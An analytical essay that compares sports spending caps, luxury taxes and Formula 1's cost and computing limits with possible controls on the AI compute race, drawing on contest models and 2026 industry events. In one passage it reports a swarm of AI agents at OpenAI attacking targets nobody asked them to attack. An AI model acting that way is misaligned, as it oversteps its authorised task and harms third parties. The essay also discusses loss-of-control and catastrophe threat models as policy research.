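# What Sports League Spending Controls Teach About Restraining the AI Compute Race

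## Spending limits in sport and the race for AI compute

In sport, a spending control is any rule a league uses to limit, price or supervise its competitors' spending. Football, baseball and motor racing all have them. Leagues introduced them because clubs without them tend to spend more than they earn, even when they can foresee the consequences. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that their industry was moving too fast, and most of the remedies they proposed depend on rivals slowing down together. These companies' biggest purchase is compute, the processing power used to build and run AI models. The question is whether rules like those in sport could also restrain a race for compute.

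### Why clubs overspend

Clubs spend money to rank above each other. Only one can win the title each season, and a club that signs a rival's best striker also weakens that rival. In a simplified case, two clubs compete for a title, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on players. If each spends £100 million, the chances are even. If one raises its spending to £150 million, its chance rises to 60 per cent. The other now has good reason to follow, and once it does, the chances are even again, but the two clubs together are spending £100 million more, much of it on higher wages. Neither can return to £100 million alone without cutting its chance to 40 per cent.

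Economists call this a contest, meaning a competition in which each side's chance of a prize depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. Real leagues are more complicated than the example, because relegation makes falling behind more expensive and some owners don't much mind losing money. But extra spending can still be sensible for each club and wasteful for the clubs as a group, which is why clubs have sometimes voted to limit themselves.

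The limits come in four families:

- A cap forbids spending above a ceiling. A hard cap is a fixed sum, such as the National Football League's yearly limit on each club's player pay. A ratio cap is a share of the competitor's own revenue or resources, and UEFA, which governs European football, uses one for squad costs.
- A luxury tax leaves the spending legal and charges for the part above a threshold, as Major League Baseball does with its largest payrolls.
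- Licensing makes permission to compete depend on meeting financial or safety conditions in advance. Professional football clubs in Germany have to show before each season that they can pay their way through it.
- Audited accounts let a league see what its competitors really spent. Formula 1 teams file theirs every year with the sport's governing body, the FIA.

These controls overlap a good deal. Formula 1 requires teams' accounts because its spending cap would be hard to enforce without them. Much of the work in checking accounts concerns related parties, meaning people or companies tied to a competitor by ownership or control, because their deals with it may be mispriced. For example, a club's owner can put in money that looks like income by having an airline they also own pay the club double the going rate for a shirt sponsorship.

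### What compute is and what it costs

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. Chips run data through the model over and over, adjusting the numbers slightly each time. Pretraining is the first stage of training. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company. Capability research is work that makes models more capable, including training and experiments but not serving customers or safety research. All these activities can run on much the same chips, and we can measure the computing they use in operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), chip-hours or money.

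The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of spending on research compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. These estimates cover one company and are no longer recent, but Epoch AI has since found that research also outweighs final runs at other developers. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, restraining the leading developers is harder, because a rival that learns what they found can copy the result for a fraction of the price.

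The sums from 2024 already look small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies, including OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable AI. Compute was its largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the prospectus it published in October 2026 for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, put the company's combined spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown more slowly, by a factor of three a year, but from a higher base. It committed to about $50 billion of compute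 for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Commitments for later years are larger and harder to add up. Forlini put Anthropic's total for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same prospectus and got roughly $800 billion. Two careful readers of one audited company's filing differed by more than $200 billion, which suggests that the effect of a spending limit will depend heavily on which commitments it counts.

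Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it, buy its products and compete with it. SpaceX, whose AI arm builds the rival Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A football auditor would want to examine these contracts for the same reason he examines a club's deals with its owner's airline, even if a minority stake doesn't give the seller control.

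No single developer controls most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI put the world's stock at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and OpenAI's share of operational compute at the end of 2025 at 10 to 15 per cent. A limit on what a developer owns would miss the compute it rents, which is much of what it uses, and the large amount it could still rent.

### How slowing down became a live question

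On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and institutional tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, only for the means to carry one out later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

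About six weeks later, the request became much more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now slow down how fast they improve their models, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next AI, which had sharply sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage.

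Instead of a halt, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the evaluator proposal immediately and on its own. But agreements between competitors to limit the rate of progress are legally difficult, and Amodei thought they would need government support.

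The other chief executives agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, set out the day, 12 September: Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", OpenAI's Sam Altman that he too wanted to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that the direction was correct, with details still to work out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the whole thing was a bid to capture the regulator. Altman, for his part, said that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) records his view that safety work need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. (Chatbot subscribers soon sued, alleging that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement.)

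Competition from China limits how far democracies can restrain AI development. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, because beyond that point the projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. A football league that limits spending does not risk being overtaken by a rival league that then threatens its country's security.

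The US government produced something milder than Amodei had asked for. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips. They agreed that companies should monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The terms include no penalty for a company that falls short and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. They create no new regulatory requirements, though they leave room for later laws.

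Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, Trump also repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Of the four families of spending controls in sport, the accord is closest to audited accounts, but its auditors are to examine safety controls, not spending. A closer counterpart would be a compute disclosure, in which a developer publishes an account, checked by an outside auditor, of how it divides its compute among uses.

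Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would go no further than the evaluators unless the whole industry did, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Sports clubs talk about wages in the same way. Yet on 30 November Anthropic acted alone, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that the delay is substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress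 on safety by January.

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help improve future ones. The six-week delay postpones training, while the waiting period postpones a use of inference inside the company, and that use becomes more important as AI takes over more of the research.

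Neither measure limits what Anthropic spends. The law that Amodei (2026) sketched in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when he announced them, would not explicitly limit spending either. He wanted risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human involvement), and pacing in general, by which he meant blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds before safety has caught up. All of these are aimed at capability. A limit on compute would restrain capability indirectly, by restricting the main thing a developer has to buy to get it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed ceilings on compute.

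### Comparisons with sport already in print

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and an international speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Others have drawn comparisons with sport, though for different purposes.

Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* is about hiring. Each laboratory, like a sports club, has a very rich backer, and star researchers can command pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But players often have long contracts, while a rival laboratory can poach a researcher at any time. The essay describes a race first for compute and then for talent, attributes both to human nature, and does not suggest capping either. Its premise that compute was becoming abundant has not held up well. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, cites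 a need for "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and lists a shortage among the risks to the business.

Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) is more relevant because it is about rules. The FIA decides how much each team may spend and much else. It blocks innovation in some areas and steers it into others. In 1994, for example, it banned electronic driver aids, partly for safety. The cars are very fast, but not as fast as engineers could make them. Twelve drivers died in races between 1970 and 1999, and one has died since 2000. Chatham House credits detailed regulation and safety innovations such as the titanium bar that protects the cockpit, so little of the improvement can be attributed to the spending limit. It suggests that financial regulators could be more willing to block some innovations and quicker to use a wider range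 of penalties. It also concedes that they might point to international competition and political lobbying in reply, and an AI regulator could do the same.

So neither piece makes the case for a spending control on compute. That case is an argument by analogy: such rules had certain effects in sport, the AI race is like sport in the ways that matter, and therefore the rules would have similar effects on AI. The analogy has to hold for every part of the design, from what the rule counts to who can punish a breach, and it may hold for only some of them. For example, a league can shut out a club that refuses its rules, but nobody has that power over every frontier AI developer. The motive for spending may differ too. The number of titles is fixed however much clubs spend, whereas Anthropic took in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. It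 is unclear whether spending controls suit a race in which competitors can earn back more than they spend on compute.

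## Deciding whether a spending limit suits the race

A spending limit helps competitors if most of what each one spends only cancels out what the others spend. Economists study this with a simple contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. The model applies to AI only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

### What a contest costs its competitors

Several equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each decides how much to spend, gets none of it back, and wins with a probability equal to its share of everyone's spending. If one rival spends x and the others together spend S, its expected profit is

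V × x/(x + S) − x

Another pound is worth spending only if it adds more than a pound to expected winnings. The last pound adds V × S/(x + S)², so the rival stops where this equals 1. All n rivals are alike and end up spending the same x, so S is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, which gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each rival wins one time in n and makes V/n² on average.

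Suppose three clubs compete for a prize of £90 million, and each spends £20 million for a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth £30 million, so each club's expected profit is £10 million. If the league caps spending at £10 million per club, each still has a one-in-three chance, but its expected profit doubles to £20 million.

If one of the three clubs secretly broke the cap while the other two obeyed it, it would do best by spending about £22.4 million. Its chance of winning would rise to 53 per cent and it would net about £25.1 million, roughly £5.1 million more than if it had complied. The other two clubs' net returns would fall from £20 million to about £11.2 million each. All three clubs are better off with the cap than without it, but each would gain by breaking it while the others comply, so the cap needs penalties that deter cheating.

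The waste grows with the number of rivals. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two thirds, and ten spend nine tenths.

Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 laboratory studies and found that subjects in the median study spent 72 per cent more than the formula predicts. At that rate, the three clubs would each spend about £34 million for a chance worth £30 million. In one experiment, the excess grew from 30 per cent with two players to 230 per cent with nine. In another, more than 40 per cent of subjects paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, apparently because they liked winning.

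One of these experiments bears directly on caps. Four people competed for a prize of 120, and the formula predicts that each would spend 22.5. Subjects who had 60 to spend averaged 29.3, while those who had only 40 averaged 21.0. The ceiling of 40 cut spending even though it was well above the predicted amount, probably by ruling out the largest mistakes. Sheremeta warns, however, that the subjects with the lower ceiling were also poorer. A company with a board and a finance department may make fewer mistakes than a student in a laboratory, but it may be just as keen to win.

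A spending cap leaves the odds of winning unchanged only if the rivals are equal. Suppose winning is worth £120 million to a leading company and £60 million to a follower. Without a cap, the leader spends £26.7 million, wins two times in three and nets £53.3 million on average, while the follower spends £13.3 million and nets £6.7 million. If both are capped at £13.3 million, the odds become even. The follower's average profit rises to £16.7 million, but the leader's falls to £46.7 million, so the leader would vote against the cap. *Transforming talent into performance* (Henriques Pereira and Lang, 2025) models a league whose clubs differ both in money and in how efficiently they turn talent into results. AI developers differ in both ways too, so the leading developer may have a selfish reason to refuse a shared cap.

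### Overinvestment in sport

Sports economists had to adapt the model because clubs need each other. Neale (1964), in *The Peculiar Economics of Professional Sports*, called this the Louis–Schmeling paradox, after two heavyweight boxers of the 1930s. Joe Louis needed an opponent as good as Max Schmeling to fill a stadium, and would have earned less without one. Szymanski (2003), in *The Economic Design of Sporting Contests*, later treated salary caps, revenue sharing and player drafts together as ways to design a contest.

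The prize in a league also depends on what the clubs spend, because better players attract more viewers. *Overinvestment in Team Sports Leagues* (Dietl, Franck and Lang, 2008) assumes that league revenue rises with the square root of total investment in talent, so each extra pound brings in less than the one before. Some spending is then useful, and clubs overinvest only when they spend more than the amount that would maximise their combined profit. Under the paper's formula, three clubs in a league where the winner takes all the revenue together spend 2.8 times that amount and lose 44 per cent of the profit they could have made.

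This result depends on how the league divides its income. In the same three-club league, clubs overspend only if the winner takes more than two thirds of the revenue. If it takes less, they spend too little, because a club that signs a better player pays the whole cost while the others share the benefit. Overspending also gets worse when spending leads to success more reliably, when the champion earns an outside prize such as a place in the Champions League, and when losing means relegation to a much poorer division. The price of talent doesn't change the proportion of profit lost, because clubs buy more talent when it is cheaper, and if the same holds for AI, cheaper chips won't end the race.

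*Contest theory and its applications in sports* (Dietl, Franck and colleagues, 2012) notes that the combined revenue of European football's five biggest leagues rose from about €1.9 billion in 1995/96 to €7.7 billion in 2007/08, while many clubs ran into serious debt and some, such as Fiorentina in 2002, went bankrupt. A common explanation was that many clubs had no real owners to restrain their managers. But the same thing happened in leagues whose clubs were profit-seeking companies, so Dietl and colleagues blamed the contest itself. The contest can only be part of the answer, because clubs in their model waste much of their profit but still expect at least to break even. A wave of bankruptcies also requires bad luck, bad judgement or owners who care more about winning than about money.

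### Three developers and a shared danger

A football club that signs too many players doesn't endanger anyone's life, but AI developers might. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled a race in which developers may cause a catastrophe while competing for a prize.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each divide their compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Developers may lose control of their AI during this period, and if one does, all three lose everything they had at stake. The risk rises with the AI's capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge grows. A developer that arrives earlier has a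 better chance of winning a commercial prize.

Each developer therefore has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. First, arriving sooner takes the prize from the others without making it bigger. Second, a developer that raises the risk of catastrophe counts only its own possible loss, which is a third of the total. Gan calls this second reason the hazard externality.

Gan compares the two by asking how much an extra month must cut cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff, before a developer will accept the delay. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by 0.25 per cent. A racing developer requires a cut of 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much. Of that, 7.5 percentage points come from the prize, half a point from the hazard externality and the remaining quarter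 of a point from ordinary impatience.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
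| Three, under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The row for three developers racing is an input. Its 18 months, 75 per cent and number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, that compute doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of the value at stake. Gan then set the importance of arriving early so that racing developers would settle on exactly the assumed 50 per cent, and fitted the productivity of safety research to the forecasters' judgement that strict government risk limits would bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 40 per cent. The 69 months is a result, but it holds only for these inputs, which Gan describes as a scenario and not as estimates.

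*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, reports that in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The assumed capability research share of 50 per cent is therefore possible, but the accounts don't show how much of that spending went to capability research.

The share of the race attributed to the prize depends on which incentive is removed first, because the two incentives multiply each other and removing either one slows the race a great deal. If the prize stops rewarding speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each developer first has to count all the hazard its own research creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and only 39 per cent of that reduction can then be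 attributed to the prize. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the prize's average share drops to 44 per cent. If the danger is below about 12 per cent, the model no longer fits, because developers would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Those figures don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but this split isn't reliable for someone who thinks the danger is that small.

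In the model, each developer races harder when there are more developers, as the table shows. But the model assumes that each new developer brings its own compute and that developers earn nothing from customers during the race. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, two developers compete on price as well as capability. That competition can reduce the profit from a better AI model, so a single dominant company has a stronger reason to expand its compute. It is unclear which effect is larger, and therefore whether having fewer developers would make the race less intense.

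Restraint by one developer does little to reduce the risk. If a single company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. The calculation assumes that the company almost ends its capability research for the whole takeoff, a far larger step than Anthropic's six-week delay. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

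The White House accord does not change the incentive to race either. Suppose its auditors got every developer to raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent. In the model, the companies respond by giving customers less compute and racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent.

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, which is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. A league can get a similar effect by sharing its revenue equally, which leaves clubs with little reason to outspend each other. In practice, though, developers would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they did publish.

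### Whether the prize is relative

A league has one title a season, but nothing fixes the number of customers for AI.

The best evidence on this comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which uses weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models from many companies. A new frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from other companies took four fifths of what it lost. Old models lost share because better ones came out. They had not got worse, and price cuts explained almost none of the decline.

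So market share depends on rivals about as much as a league position does. But the market grew roughly twelvefold over a typical model's first year, which no football league has done, and the median frontier model still on sale after that year was earning only 8 per cent less than before. Shares fell fastest in programming, took seven months to halve in role-play, and didn't fall at all in translation. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's buyers, who can do it by changing one line of code.

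Overinvestment depends on how much more the winner gets than the others. Twelve weeks at the top is a small prize, and a company that loses the lead can win it back with its next model. A lead would be worth much more if the first company to automate AI research could stay ahead for good. Gan's fitted numbers fall between these two cases. In them, a year's lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a lead would be worth in a takeoff, because no takeoff has happened.

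### Whether the extra spending is wasted

In Tullock's contest, all spending is waste. In football, most spending is a transfer to the players, who get higher wages for much the same football, while much of the spending in AI buys something the public wants.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70 per cent a year, mostly because companies release better models rather than cutting the price of old ones. They then compared two effects of a new model: it takes business from rivals, which benefits its maker but not society, and it gives buyers benefits they don't pay for. The first effect was about three quarters as large as the second, which would mean the race involves too little investment. This is the opposite of the finding for a winner-takes-all football league, and it counts heavily against copying football's reason for a cap. However,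 the estimate assumes a particular pattern of demand and that companies' strategies stay fixed, and it leaves out the danger of the models.

How much a spending limit would slow AI developers depends on the supply of chips. Sports economists distinguish leagues with a fixed pool of talent, such as the major American ones, from European leagues that can recruit worldwide. If the pool is fixed, extra money mostly raises wages, and a cap mostly lowers them. Chips are scarce now and new factories take years to build, so a dollar limit might at first reduce chip prices more than it reduces computing. Over time, lower prices would lead to fewer factories, and the limit would begin to reduce computing more. Chip suppliers would lose money either way, as players do under a salary cap.

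### Whether rivals need each other

The premise that competitors need strong rivals does not hold for AI developers. Real Madrid needs strong opponents, but Dietl and colleagues point out that Toyota and Microsoft are better off with weak ones. AI developers are in the same position as Toyota and Microsoft. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic could still sell all its products and would gain customers.

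Even in sport, the need for close competition is less certain than leagues tend to claim. Szymanski surveyed 22 studies of whether fans prefer an uncertain result. Ten clearly supported the idea, seven supported it weakly and five contradicted it. Clubs do need opponents and a championship that everyone recognises. Rival leagues in North America rarely lasted long, and those that seriously challenged the established league ended up merging with it. A club that leaves its league therefore has little to sell, which gives the league its hold over its members.

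An AI developer that left a compute agreement could keep selling the same models to the same customers. The agreement would therefore need some outside power to penalize developers that refused to take part, and it would still have to deal with rivals outside it. Developers do share an interest in nobody causing a catastrophe, but how strongly that unites them depends on how large they think the danger is.

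### Who bears the harm

When a football club overspends, the damage falls mostly on people who chose to be involved, such as owners and lenders who lose money and supporters who may lose their club. An AI catastrophe would harm people who never chose to take part in the race. Gan's common rule ignores them because it maximises only the value of the three companies. It also ignores what customers would lose by waiting for better models. A government that considered everyone's interests might therefore choose a faster or slower pace than the companies would agree on, depending on whether it thought the loss to customers or the harm from a catastrophe was larger.

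The shared danger can also change the companies' incentives. In the football example, cheating was the better choice whether or not the others obeyed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two companies whose progress risks ending both companies' profits for good. If the risk is small compared with the profits, each company carries on whatever its rival does, much as in football. If the risk is large, each prefers to stop provided that the other does too, so neither wants to cheat on an agreement it trusts. The difficulty is getting both to stop when neither is sure the other will.

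The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described their position in roughly this way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis, asked in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it, said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". They gave up nothing by saying so, so their answers shouldn't be given too much weight.

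If the companies are right about their own preferences, information can partly replace the fines that football relies on. A company that sees its rival stop can safely stop as well. If it finds out too late, racing forever can become the rational choice, and with too little trust it is the only outcome. With moderate trust, however, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, and only very fast detection removes that temptation. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies choose their speed while safety improves at a steady rate. Low risk again leads to perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, and pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their internal models can do.

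### Whether the public gains from the race

The case for leaving the race alone is that it gives the public better and cheaper AI every few months. Buyers keep much of the benefit, and slower research would hurt them by delaying both better models and the day when compute now used for research becomes free to serve customers, as Gan explains in the companion paper. A cartel of developers might also use a spending limit to avoid competing.

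But none of these benefits would survive a catastrophe, and falling prices are not evidence of how likely one is. In Gan's scenario, a rule that adds at most a year to the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. Another 39 months lower it by a further 41 points, so the first year of delay reduces the risk more than twice as much per month as the rest. Even if racing at full speed carries a risk of 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. Few improvements in chatbots would justify that much extra risk. But if the true risk is very small, the benefits of competition could easily outweigh it, and a spending limit would then do harm.

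The argument that persuaded football clubs to limit spending, that they were wasting their own money, is a weak reason to limit compute. The danger to people outside the AI companies is a much better reason, and it calls for a different kind of limit. Football's caps are meant to save money, whereas the common rule in Gan's model saves none, because each company keeps all its compute and moves most of what it used for capability research to serving customers. A ceiling on total compute would reduce that service as well as the research, so the public would give up more than necessary for the same delay.

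## Choosing what to count

Any limit on capability research needs a number that a developer can report and an outsider can check. Competitors that can't spend more on what the number counts will then spend more on something else that helps them win. Formula 1 has faced this problem both with its limit on team spending and with its separate limit on the computing teams use to simulate the air flowing over their cars. The computing limit is the closest rule in sport to a limit on AI compute.

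### What the Formula 1 cost cap counts

Formula 1's cost cap began in 2021, years after a voluntary pact among the teams had broken down. The FIA's *Section D* (2026), which contains the financial regulations, sets the cap at $215 million for a year with up to 24 races and adds $1.8 million for each extra race.

A team starts with the total costs of the companies that do its racing work, subtracts a long list of excluded costs, and makes some adjustments. The result must not exceed the cap. The exclusions include drivers' pay, the pay of the three other best-paid people, marketing, property, tax, interest, the legal, finance and personnel departments, and flights and hotels for races. The cap also excludes a team's engines, up to a maximum price, because engine makers have their own cap.

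According to *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (Barretto, 2026), the cap is meant to cover whatever directly affects the car's performance. That explains why marketing is exempt, but not why a team's best-paid engineer is, since that engineer presumably affects the car a great deal. A team that has reached the cap can still outbid a rival for a driver or a technical director. A limit on compute would leave a similar gap, since a developer short of chips could still bid for the researchers who make the best use of them.

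The adjustments deal with costs that a team might otherwise hide. A purchase from a related party counts at its fair value if that is higher than the price the team paid. Research counts in the year the team does it, even if the team's accounts spread the cost over later years. Equipment counts through depreciation, which spreads its price evenly over its working life, so a $10 million machine that lasts ten years adds $1 million a year.

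Equipment only came under the main cap in 2026, so teams had a reason to write off their machines early, while depreciation didn't count. The FIA therefore adds back any accelerated write-off from 2023 to 2025 if the team keeps using the machine. An AI developer that expected a spending limit to start in January could likewise write off its chips in December.

These changes explain most of what looks like a large increase in the cap. The cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023 to 2025, plus inflation. The new figure is $80 million above the $135 million base, but Barretto calls the change "roughly neutral" overall. Formula 1 used to limit capital spending separately, to $36 million over any four years. It scrapped that limit and counted depreciation under the main cap instead.

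Formula 1 also changed how it counts staff costs. Teams used to divide an engineer's pay between Formula 1 and other projects. Now the whole cost counts if the engineer spends any time on Formula 1, with a few exceptions, such as people who also help supply engines to other teams. But the cap no longer covers health and safety or catering, which was one of the disputed items when Red Bull breached the cap in 2021.

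The separate cap for engine makers rose for similar reasons. It started at $95 million in 2023 and was due to reach $130 million in 2026, plus inflation. When Formula 1 removed the engine makers' limit on capital spending as well, it raised the cap to $190 million.

Formula 1 raised the headline figure for its main cap by 59 per cent, but that does not mean it loosened the cap by that much. A headline figure for AI would be just as hard to interpret without its definitions. A data centre that costs $20 billion could count in full in the year a developer buys it, or be spread over five or ten years. Counting it all in the first year would favour developers that rent, while spreading it over ten would favour developers willing to claim that their chips will still be useful in a decade.

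Knowledge is also hard to account for, because it can move from one budget to another at no cost. Red Bull, Aston Martin and Mercedes all have sister businesses that do engineering outside Formula 1, and rivals have long suspected that useful data from this work reaches the racing teams. Coop (2026) reported in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole* that teams must separate the two kinds of work physically and digitally from 2027. The two groups of staff may still use the same simulators and wind tunnels, but in principle not at the same time, and teams must log who has access to what. Google and SpaceX also develop frontier AI within much larger businesses, where a useful result could come from a department that the limit doesn't cover.

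### How Formula 1 rations computing

Before a Formula 1 team makes a new part, it usually tests the shape on a computer. The method, computational fluid dynamics (CFD), divides the air around a digital car into millions of cells and calculates how the air flows between them. The team then tests the promising shapes on a scale model in a wind tunnel. The FIA's *Section F* (2026), the operational regulations, limits both kinds of testing.

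It measures computing in allocation unit hours (AUh), with this formula:

AUh = (NCU × NSS × CCF) / 3600

NCU is the number of processor cores the simulation uses, NSS is the number of seconds it takes, and CCF is the processors' peak clock frequency in gigahertz, or billions of cycles per second. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Running one core with a peak frequency of 3 gigahertz for an hour therefore uses three units.

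The standard allowance is 6 million units per testing period, and there are six periods a year, each about eight to ten weeks long. That is enough to run about 1,490 cores at 3 gigahertz day and night for eight weeks.

A team may also simulate only 2,000 new shapes per period, however little computing each one takes. In the wind tunnel, it may make up to 320 runs, with the wind on for up to 80 hours and the tunnel in use for up to 400 hours. Each team's allowance depends on its place in the championship. The champion gets 70 per cent of the standard amount, and each place further down adds five percentage points, up to 115 per cent for tenth place or lower and for new teams.

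| Championship place | Share of standard | Computing (million AUh) | New shapes simulated | Wind tunnel runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 4.2 | 1,400 | 224 |
| 3rd | 80% | 4.8 | 1,600 | 256 |
| 7th | 100% | 6.0 | 2,000 | 320 |
| 10th or lower, or new | 115% | 6.9 | 2,300 | 368 |

The last team therefore gets 64 per cent more than the champion. McLaren was the champion at the start of 2026, and RacingNews365 put Red Bull, third in 2025, on 80 per cent. The scale resets halfway through each year. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* gives the example of Haas, which fell from sixth to eighth in the second half of 2025 and gained 32 wind tunnel runs and 200 simulated shapes per period.

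Formula 1 wants close racing, so helping the slower teams makes sense. If an AI limit is meant to reduce danger, there is no such reason to help the developers in second and third place catch up, and closer competition might well speed up the race.

Much of the regulation tries to stop teams from getting simulation that the formula doesn't count. A team must declare its processors in advance, and they must all be one type that every other team could also buy. It can't lower its reported usage by reporting a slower clock speed, because the formula doesn't allow a speed below the manufacturer's standard. A simulation counts no matter who runs it, if the results reach the team. Simulating a half-size car, or a car in water, also counts, because it still shows how air flows over the real one.

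Teams report their usage within 14 days of the end of each period and keep a record for two years of every shape they simulate. A team that exceeds its allowance loses at least ten times the excess from a later period's allowance. For example, a team that makes 325 wind tunnel runs when it is allowed 320 may make at most 270 in the next period.

### How teams got more from their allowance

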